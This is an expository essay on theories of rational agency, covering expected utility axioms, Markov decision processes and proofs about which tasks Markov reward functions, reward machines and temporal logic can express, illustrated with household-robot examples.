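# What theories of rational agency can express and yield, and how far they are from practical optimization

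## What a theory of rational agency is, and two demands on it

A theory of rational agency is a formal account of what an agent believes and wants, and of which choices are right given those beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use such theories. The standard one, expected utility theory, recommends the option whose results are best on average, judged by the agent's own goal.

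The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three components, and most of the theory's relatives have some version of them. The agent has beliefs, represented by a probability for each thing that might be the case. It has a goal, represented by a utility function that assigns a number to each possible consequence. It also has a rule of choice that combines the two. The encyclopedia's example is a cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelet when the egg could be rotten. Suppose a large omelet is worth 1 to the cook, a small one 0.7 and a ruined one 0. If she thinks the egg is 90% likely to be fresh, cracking it is worth 0.9 on average, which is more than 0.7, so she should crack it. If she thinks it is only 60% likely to be fresh, cracking it is worth 0.6, so the same goal and rule tell her to leave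 it out.

Because the parts are separate, they can also go wrong separately. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But a harmless goal does not make it safe, because if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, it sets the pizza down in traffic.

Expected utility theory places very few limits on what an agent's goal can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, lists three uses for the theory: an agent can use it to decide what to do, an onlooker can use it to judge whether the agent decided well, and a scientist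 can use it to explain and predict behaviour. Bermúdez argues that no single way of filling in the theory's details serves all three. Buchak mostly accepts this, though she doubts his further claim that the theory therefore serves none of them. An agent's designer relies mainly on the first use, because the designer wants the theory to produce the agent's choices.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

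An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the agent. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If a lottery L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

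The numbers must come from something more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one coin flip is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first flip has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, and then the second flip has the higher average, 5 against 3.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using lotteries to measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and we adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If this happens when the lottery gives Cardiff with probability 3/4, then with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility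 is ¼·0 + ¾·1 = 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The two scales differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

This procedure assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended this assumption with a theorem that starts from her preferences alone and requires them to satisfy four axioms. Below, "likes at least as much" covers both preference and indifference.

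- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. A commuter who compares the bus with a taxi either prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. A buyer who ranks the red car above the blue one and the blue above the green also ranks the red above the green.
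- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. People cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it likes a given chance of B, with C otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

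The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. So an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

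None of the axioms is beyond dispute. It is far from obvious that a sensible person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Independence has a famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose a lottery has 100 equally likely tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500. Independence rules out the switch because both options changed in the same way, and no utility function fits both choices.

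The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as in a casino. Outside a casino, an agent has to supply its own. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences over acts with uncertain results meet a longer list of axioms, they determine both a probability function and a utility function. The probability function represents the agent's beliefs, so these too can be inferred from its preferences.

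### Choosing over time

The cook and the traveller each choose once. A household robot whose owner asks it to fill a tub and then stop has to choose repeatedly, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. The robot may also be unsure what situation it is in. If steam fogs its camera, it has only a probability for each water level.

In Levine's vocabulary, an agent receives an observation and takes an action at each step. Its history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. A trajectory is the complete course of events, including the parts the agent never observes. A policy and a model of how the world responds together determine the probability of every trajectory. A policy is therefore a kind of lottery over trajectories, and expected utility theory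 applies as before. Each trajectory is assigned a utility, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical signal, mostly works with a simpler model, the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states, one of them the starting state;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
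- a reward function, which scores each step;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the standard form the agent sees the state directly, so its policy needs only the current state. The reward function is Markov too: it scores a step from the current state, the action and the next state alone, without memory of anything earlier. If the rewards along the way are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return is

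G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each minute the tap runs, except the minute in which the tub fills, which earns 10 points and ends the process. Let γ be 0.9. If the tub fills in the third minute, the return is −1 + 0.9·(−1) + 0.81·10 = 6.2. If the water pressure is low and the tub takes four minutes, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. If the two cases are equally likely, the policy "run the tap until the tub is full" has an expected return of 5.39. Researchers call this the value of the policy, and the agent's rule is to pick a policy with the highest possible value.

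A discounted return is itself a utility for a whole trajectory, but it must be calculated from the scores that a Markov reward function gives to single steps. A general utility function can assign any number to a trajectory, without this restriction.

### Expressiveness and coherence

Someone who wants to use a theory of rational agency to get a certain behaviour out of an agent must be able to state that behaviour as a goal, and the stated goal must then produce the behaviour. A specification is a goal written in the theory's language, whether as a utility function, a reward function or a logical formula. The theory's expressiveness is the range of behaviours, or rankings of behaviours, that its specifications can describe. The theory is coherent if a specification, together with the theory's rule of choice, yields the behaviour it was meant to describe.

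A theory can meet one demand and fail the other. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function realizes the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value.

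Now suppose Bob is on a grid of squares, where the state is his position, and his task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Abel and colleagues report that no Markov reward function ranks these four above all the others. A move left from a given square earns the same reward whether or not the previous move was also to the left. And a policy that goes left everywhere except in one square differs so little from "always left" that it is hard to separate their values with a reward function. Alice therefore has no reward function to give Bob for this task, even if he would perfectly maximize any he got. The limit is in what Markov reward functions can express, since a programmer could write any of the four policies in one line of code.

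An example of the opposite failure needs a goal so simple that its wording can't be at fault. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives such an example, the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get more money, so it should clearly take the $10 bill.

The agent is a short program with access to its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. Before acting, it spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It then follows a rule that seems a reasonable way to pursue money. If it has found a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", and suppose a proof of P exists. Given enough time, the agent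 finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true.

The logician Martin Löb showed that if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. More time to think does not help, because a longer search lets the agent find the bad proof.

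Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example slightly by making the five the action that follows a successful proof and the ten the default. In a more even-handed version, which bill the agent takes depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. An agent certain that it will take the five assigns zero probability to taking the ten, so calculating the expected utility conditional on taking the ten involves dividing zero by zero.

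Unlike the drone with the bad map, this agent has no false beliefs about the payoffs in its world. It has the right goal and knows the world's rules, but it behaves wrongly because of how it works out what each action would lead to.

The coherence of a theory is different from preference coherence, which means that an agent's preferences satisfy consistency axioms such as transitivity. Levine uses the term "coherence theorems" for results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derive utility maximization from such axioms. One common defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them may fall for a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with. But preference coherence does not guarantee that the agent behaves as its designer meant, which is what the coherence of a theory requires. The agent in the five-and-ten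 problem consistently ranks $10 above $5 and $5 above nothing, yet it may still take the $5. Conversely, a robot with no ranking at all between two brands of bath salts violates the completeness axiom but may still fill the tub just as its owner wished.

### The tub

In *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) hope to build robots that include general household helpers. Filling a tub and then stopping is among the most modest jobs such a robot could do. It is an ordinary task, meaning a limited everyday job with an implied end and implied bounds. The end is a full tub. The bounds are that the robot should turn off the tap, keep the floor dry, not take all evening, and leave the rest of the house alone, which the owner would probably not think to mention.

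The task has an ancestor in two talks from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to direct advanced AI. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an advanced agent that is to fill a cauldron, and writes its utility function as 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares gives the same function to the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia*. For the household robot the corresponding specification is

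u = 1 if the tub is full, and 0 if it is not.

Both demands apply to this one line. We can ask whether this specification, or any longer one, captures "fill the tub and then stop" along with everything the owner took for granted. We can also ask what an agent that maximizes the specification's expected value would go on to do. Soares's broom does not strictly maximize. Its program searches through actions for as long as time allows and outputs one with a relatively high expected score.

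That kind of limited search belongs to practical optimization, the methods engineers use to make working systems perform well. The main ones are search with limited computation and training by gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps to reduce a measured error. For example, engineers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. They then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences, and solve math and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

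## Tasks that a reward function cannot state

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated in 2004. It holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives step by step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if both this definition and the reward hypothesis are right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve AI.

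The hypothesis is hard to test as stated because "goals and purposes" could mean almost anything. Researchers therefore define what counts as a task, then ask whether some reward function can express a given task.

### Three ways to say what a task is

Abel and colleagues give three definitions of a task, each of which lets the designer, Alice, say something different about the behaviour she wants.

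- A set of acceptable policies, as in the previous section's grid example.
- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks some policies above others, for instance as great, good and terrible, and may leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks courses of events of a fixed length. She might want the robot to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get to a halfway point within twenty.

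Defining a task by its best policy alone would be simpler, but it would leave out how the other policies compare. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a goal square quickly, and another square is on fire. We can't tell from the best policy whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Alice surely cares about the difference, because a robot that is still learning will do many things other than the best one.

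A reward function can express a set of acceptable policies by either of two standards. The strict standard, used in the grid example, requires all acceptable policies to have the same value. The looser one lets their values differ, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express.

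### The same action in both states

Two states, A and B, are enough for a proof. The agent starts in A, and the states alternate whatever it does. In each state it chooses action 1 or action 2, and its task is to use the same action in both. The policy (1,2) uses action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and the other three policies are written the same way. Only (1,1) and (2,2) are acceptable.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions in state A, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards in state B. The next state is always the same, so it cannot affect the reward. The policy (i,j) earns aᵢ on the first step, bⱼ on the second, aᵢ on the third and so on, so its value is

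V(i,j) = aᵢ + γ·bⱼ + γ²·aᵢ + γ³·bⱼ + … = (aᵢ + γ·bⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Now add up the values of the two acceptable policies, and then those of the two unacceptable ones. Both sums contain each of the four rewards once, so

V(1,1) + V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(2,1)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards works, even by the looser standard.

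Suppose γ is 0.9 and Alice gives a reward of 1 for action 1 in either state. Then (1,1) is worth 10, (1,2) about 5.3, (2,1) about 4.7, and (2,2) 0. She could settle for this, since an agent that maximized the reward perfectly would use action 1 throughout and so do the task. But the other acceptable policy, (2,2), has the lowest value of the four. An agent that was already doing the task by using action 2 throughout would get more reward if it began mixing the two actions.

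Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the mirror-image case, in which the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Changing the discount factor or the way the states follow one another does not help. The general reason appears in another of their proofs. If a reward function ranks a set of policies above all others, we can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. This is possible because any policy short of the best can be improved by changing its action in some state, and a chain of such improvements leads to the best. But to get from (1,1) to (2,2) one change at a time, we have to pass through (1,2) or (2,1), which are outside the set. Similarly, a robot can't get from "always left" to "always up" without passing through policies that go left in some squares and up in others.

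We can also show this geometrically by describing each policy as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Each number gives how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the rewards are the weights. A reward function with a pass mark therefore makes a straight cut through the space of policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such a cut can separate good policies from bad exactly when the smallest convex regions around the two groups do not touch. In the two-state example, the four policies are the corners of a parallelogram, and the acceptable ones sit at opposite corners. The diagonals cross, so no straight cut can separate the acceptable policies from the other two.

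Everyday rules often have this form. Suppose a robot receptionist must greet each guest and then give directions to the room, using either English or French for both. If the state records only which part of the conversation the robot has reached, French directions earn the same reward after an English greeting as after a French one.

A small memory fixes this. In the two-state example, the state can also record the agent's first action, and the reward function can give 1 point for every later action that matches it. With γ = 0.9, always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 both yield 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A policy that mixes the two actions gets a match only every other step and yields about 4.3. The reward function is again Markov, because the memory is now part of the state. For the receptionist, the state would record the language of the greeting.

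### Finding a reward function when one exists

Some tasks have a suitable reward function and others do not. To find out which kind she has, Alice can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues that takes a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies. It works as follows.

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
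2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, work out how often it takes each action in each state, again with later visits counting for less.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least some margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If ε comes out above zero, the rewards that achieve it express the task. Otherwise no reward function does.

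The algorithm can ignore policies beyond the fringe. As described above, a chain of one-state improvements leads from any bad policy to the best one. That chain has to pass through the fringe, so the bad policy is worth no more than some fringe policy. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 policies, but two acceptable policies have a fringe of at most 40. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and similar algorithms handle orderings of policies and of trajectories.

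Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their basic environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much these policies differed from one another. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies in each, and checked whether a reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew larger, and fell most sharply as the policies within a set became less alike. More tasks were expressible by the looser standard than by the strict one. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not just contrived exceptions. But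 a random pair of policies doesn't much resemble a job anyone wants done, so we can't infer from the experiment how often Alice would run into the problem in practice.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward function that the algorithm had produced. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, in which the robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The task had two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Under either one, a robot next to the fire chose a move that could not end in the fire and waited for a slip to carry it onwards. The agent trained for 250 episodes of ten steps using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. On average over 50 runs, it quickly learned one of the acceptable policies from the designed rewards. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and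 −1 for the fire, its policy ended up slightly different from the acceptable ones, because those rewards favour somewhat different behaviour.

Alice has to give the algorithm both the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment. Someone who has these already knows most of what the agent was supposed to learn. A reward function that expresses the task in one environment also may not express it in another. Abel and colleagues give an example with two environments. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. They show that some reward function based on the current state expresses this task in each environment, but no single one does so in both.

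### Which preferences fit a reward function

Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They begin with preferences over histories and over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the agent always prefers the first policy's lottery to the second's.

If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u for histories. The reward at each step can then be the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximizing expected reward is the same as maximizing expected utility. In this sense the hypothesis is trivially true of any goal that satisfies the axioms. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it can require remembering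 the entire history.

Markov rewards need a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two lotteries over what happens afterwards, and write t·A for "t, and then A". The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that the agent prefers t·A to t·B exactly γ(t) times as strongly as it prefers A to B. To avoid talking about strengths of preference, Bowling and colleagues write this as indifference between two lotteries:

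- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

When γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are coin flips. Suppose t is a ten-minute wait, A is a concert and B is a film. One lottery gives either the wait followed by the concert, or the film straight away. The other gives either the wait followed by the film, or the concert straight away. Both lotteries give an even chance of the concert and an even chance of a wait, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which event the wait delays. When γ(t) is below 1, the agent cares which event is delayed, by a fixed proportion.

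In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B))

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t. If we write r(t) for its utility, we get

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

This is the discounted return from the previous section, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function r and discount γ represent them in this way.

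The robot receptionist's owner prefers English directions after an English greeting and French directions after a French one. These preferences break the fifth axiom. Because γ(t) is never negative, a first step can weaken or remove a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel's two-state task fails because it breaks the same axiom.

The owner is not irrational. If a consistent conversation has a utility of 1 and a mixed one has a utility of 0, her preferences satisfy the other four axioms. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is therefore a different kind of requirement from transitivity. An agent that violates transitivity arguably has something wrong with its preferences, but an agent may violate temporal γ-indifference simply because it cares how the parts of a history fit together.

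Another of Abel's counterexamples is less convincing under this treatment. In it, the one acceptable policy differs from a bad policy only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can separate the two policies, but they also lead to the same histories, so it seems fair that Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences from the start.

### Several objectives, risk, and what the agent could have done

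Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of task that people want done. They define a task as a complete ranking of policies. They concede that a weaker definition would make the problem trivial, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward function. They prefer the ranking because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward function must also rank the imperfect policies it does find.

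Skalse and Abate's first kind of task has several objectives. Suppose a cleaning robot serves two flatmates, Ana and Ben, who have separate reward functions. Cleaning only Ana's room has an expected value of 10 for her and 0 for him. Cleaning only Ben's gives 0 and 10, and dividing the time gives 5 and 5. If we rank these policies by how well the worse-off flatmate does, dividing the time is best. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can express a combination of objectives only if it amounts to a weighted sum. With weights w₁ and w₂, the three policies score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂. The last score is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. They show that a single Markov reward function also cannot express strict priorities or minimum thresholds, apart from degenerate cases.

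Limits on averages cause a deeper problem, as Bowling and colleagues show with an example much like the following. A courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging no more than one complaint a week. A busy week brings 10 parcels and 2 complaints, a quiet week brings 4 parcels and no complaints, and a week off brings neither. The courier prefers a certain quiet week to a certain busy week, because the busy week breaks the limit. But if each is mixed with an even chance of a week off, the busy option averages 5 parcels and 1 complaint, which is within the limit, while the quiet option averages only 2 parcels. The courier now prefers the busy option, which violates independence. So no utility function over histories can express the courier's goal, whether or not it comes from a Markov reward.

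The next kind of task involves risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a reward of 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the sure 5. Expected utility theory can easily express this preference. If utility is the square root of the total reward, for example, the sure option has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that no second reward function can have a return that is always the square root of the first one's return if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit.

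Here too, the best choice depends on what the agent has already earned, but under a Markov reward there is always a best policy that ignores this. For example, an agent with a square-root utility that has collected 100 points should take the gamble, because the average of √111 and √100 is slightly more than √105. Skalse and Abate admit that a suitable second reward function can exist in some environments where few trajectories are possible. But the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to find it, and it would not work elsewhere.

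Skalse and Abate call the last kind of task modal, because it concerns what is possible rather than what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. The owner of the tub-filling robot might similarly want it never to get into a position from which it can't reach the tap. In a flat that the designer knows, she can list all such positions and penalize them, but the list would be wrong in another flat. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can always express a modal task in a single given environment. They also prove that no ordinary reward function can express the task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

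*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a shorter paper about the same three kinds of task, argues that results like these refute Sutton's hypothesis. This conclusion follows if a goal is a full ranking of policies and the reward must be Markov. Someone who thinks a goal only picks out the best behaviour can resist it in many cases. A task without a reward function may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms that already solve some tasks of each kind by other means, such as training directly on several reward signals ranked by priority.

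### Convenience, and the price of a richer state

If Markov rewards leave out so much, why does the field use them? Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, answer that the history of rewards has had much less to do with what they can express than with how easy they are to compute with. The main advantage is dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long problem into single steps. Under a Markov reward, the best achievable value of a state depends only on the next reward and on the values of the states that might follow:

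V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of the expected reward plus γ times the expected V(next state)

An algorithm can start with a rough guess for every state and apply this equation repeatedly until the guesses settle, without having to process whole histories.

Abel and Ho compare a goal to a sentence. The reward function is the wording, and the ranking of policies it produces is the meaning, so two quite different reward functions can mean the same thing. They also compare about a dozen languages for goals by what each can express and how well it suits computation. Several of these, including risk-sensitive goals, constraints and temporal logic, can express more than Markov rewards can. Abel and Ho slightly overstate the original theorem when they write informally that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. The proof shows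 only that some environments have such a set. An environment with one state and two actions has none, because a reward function can favour either action or treat them equally.

A defender of rewards can answer most of this section by pointing out that we chose the states, so we can add whatever the reward depends on. This often works well. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Whether arriving at the office deserves a reward depends on whether the robot has already been to the coffee machine, so the state must record that yes-or-no fact along with the robot's position. For the agent with the square-root utility, the state can include the total so far, and each reward can be the increase in that total's square root. The tub task needs a memory as well, because after the owner has had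 her bath and pulled the plug, the tub is as empty as it was at the start, and a robot that sees only the water level will fill it again. This problem never arose in the previous section's calculation because the process ended when the tub was full.

Reward machines, small automata that keep track of such facts, do this systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as holding just enough memory to make a reward Markov, so that standard algorithms can use it.

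Storing one yes-or-no fact about the past in the state doubles the number of states, and storing ten multiplies it by 1,024. At the extreme, the state is the entire history. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ different histories of twenty steps, and an agent will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that it is sensible to learn from rewards based on the full history. A richer state therefore loses some of the computational convenience that motivated Markov rewards.

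The designer must also decide what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that an ordinary reward machine needs a suitable labelling function, a rule that detects when a relevant event has occurred. For the receptionist, this would be a program that recognizes which language the robot is speaking. A designer who supplies this function states part of the task in the description of the world instead of in the reward. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, also point out that reward machines cannot count without limit, because their memory is fixed. A robot that must bring back as many glasses as it took out, however many that was, needs a memory that can grow.

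A reward function cannot state some goals, however much the agent remembers. The courier's limit on average complaints violates the independence axiom, so adding detail to the history does not help. A complete record of the robot's evening includes every position it was in, but not whether it could have reached the tap from each one.

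## Richer languages for goals and the cost of optimizing them

Markov rewards are only one way to write down a goal. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare seventeen formalisms, each consisting of a language for goals and a rule that turns every goal into a ranking of policies. Some are widely used, while others are mathematical ideals that nobody expects to run on a computer. Subramani and colleagues argue that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize with current techniques.

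### One errand in two languages

The owner of a household robot asks it to fetch the post, then lock the door, and never leave the door open at night. Success depends on the order of events and on every future night, so the robot's current position isn't enough to judge whether it is doing well.

A reward machine handles the order with a small memory. It has a set of memory states, a rule for moving between them when something relevant happens, and a reward function for each move. It also has a discount factor, as Markov rewards do. Four memory states are enough for the errand:

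| Memory state | What happens | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post not fetched | The robot picks up the post | Post fetched | 0 |
| Post fetched | The robot locks the door | Errand done | 10 |
| Any state but "failed" | The door is open at night | Failed | −10 |

Anything else leaves the memory unchanged and earns nothing. For example, the robot earns no reward if it locks the door before it has the post. Suppose it goes out, picks up the post, comes back, checks that the door has caught on its latch, and locks it in the fifth step. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁴·10 = 6.56. Adding this memory to the environment's state multiplies the number of states by four.

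The word "never" causes more trouble. Suppose the robot skips the check and locks the door in the fourth step, but the door hasn't caught and swings open that night, in step 50. The return is 0.9³·10 − 0.9⁴⁹·10 = 7.29 − 0.06 = 7.23, so the careless robot gets a higher return than the careful one. A larger penalty would fix this case, but discounting makes any fixed penalty negligible if the failure comes late enough.

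Linear temporal logic, or LTL, has no discounting. A formula in this language is either true or false of a whole trajectory. It combines statements about single steps using "and" (∧), "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), together with four operators for time:

- ○A: A is true at the next step;
- □A: A is true now and at every later step;
- ◇A: A is true now or at some later step;
- A U B: B becomes true at some point, and A is true until then.

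We can build the errand up in stages.

1. ◇lock: at some point, the robot locks the door.
2. ◇(post ∧ ◇lock): at some point, the robot picks up the post, and then or later it locks the door.
3. □¬(night ∧ open): it is never night with the door open.
4. ◇(post ∧ ◇lock) ∧ □¬(night ∧ open): both the second and the third formula are true.

The value of a policy is the probability that the formula is true under that policy. If the careful robot's door stays shut every night, that robot's policy has value 1, and the careless robot's policy has value 0.

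This formula may not be what the owner meant. If the letterbox is outside, a robot that starts after dark can't fetch the post without making the formula false, because it has to open the door for a moment. She said "leave open", so she probably wanted the robot to shut the door behind it. The formula □((night ∧ open) → ○¬open) is closer to this, since it requires a door that is open at night to be shut one step later. Both versions are also very coarse, because a robot that never fetches the post scores 0, and so does one that does everything right for ten years and then forgets to shut the door once. Subramani and colleagues point out that LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because it has only two possible scores.

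### Learning from a formula

A robot that has to learn by trial and error faces a further difficulty. A standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that, after a limited number of interactions, it very probably has a policy that is close to the best. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that this guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that after some fixed number of steps we always know whether it is true.

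A choice between two latches illustrates the problem. One never fails, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each night. Over an endless series of nights the second latch is certain to fail, so the probability of satisfying "the door is never open at night" is 1 with the first latch and 0 with the second. A robot that tries the bad latch for 1,000 nights has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. More trials would help with this latch, but another might fail once in a billion nights, and no fixed number of trials is enough for every possible latch. If the owner cares only about the next 30 nights, even the bad latch succeeds with probability 99.997%, so it hardly matters if the robot picks the wrong one.

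Neither half of the errand is decidable within a finite horizon. The robot might still fetch the post no matter how long it has failed to, and the door might be open tomorrow no matter how many nights it has stayed shut. But an ordinary errand usually has an implied deadline. "Fetch the post and lock the door within the hour, and keep the door shut tonight" is decidable by morning, and may well be all the owner meant. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for goals that have no end, such as keeping a dangerous machine safe for as long as it exists.

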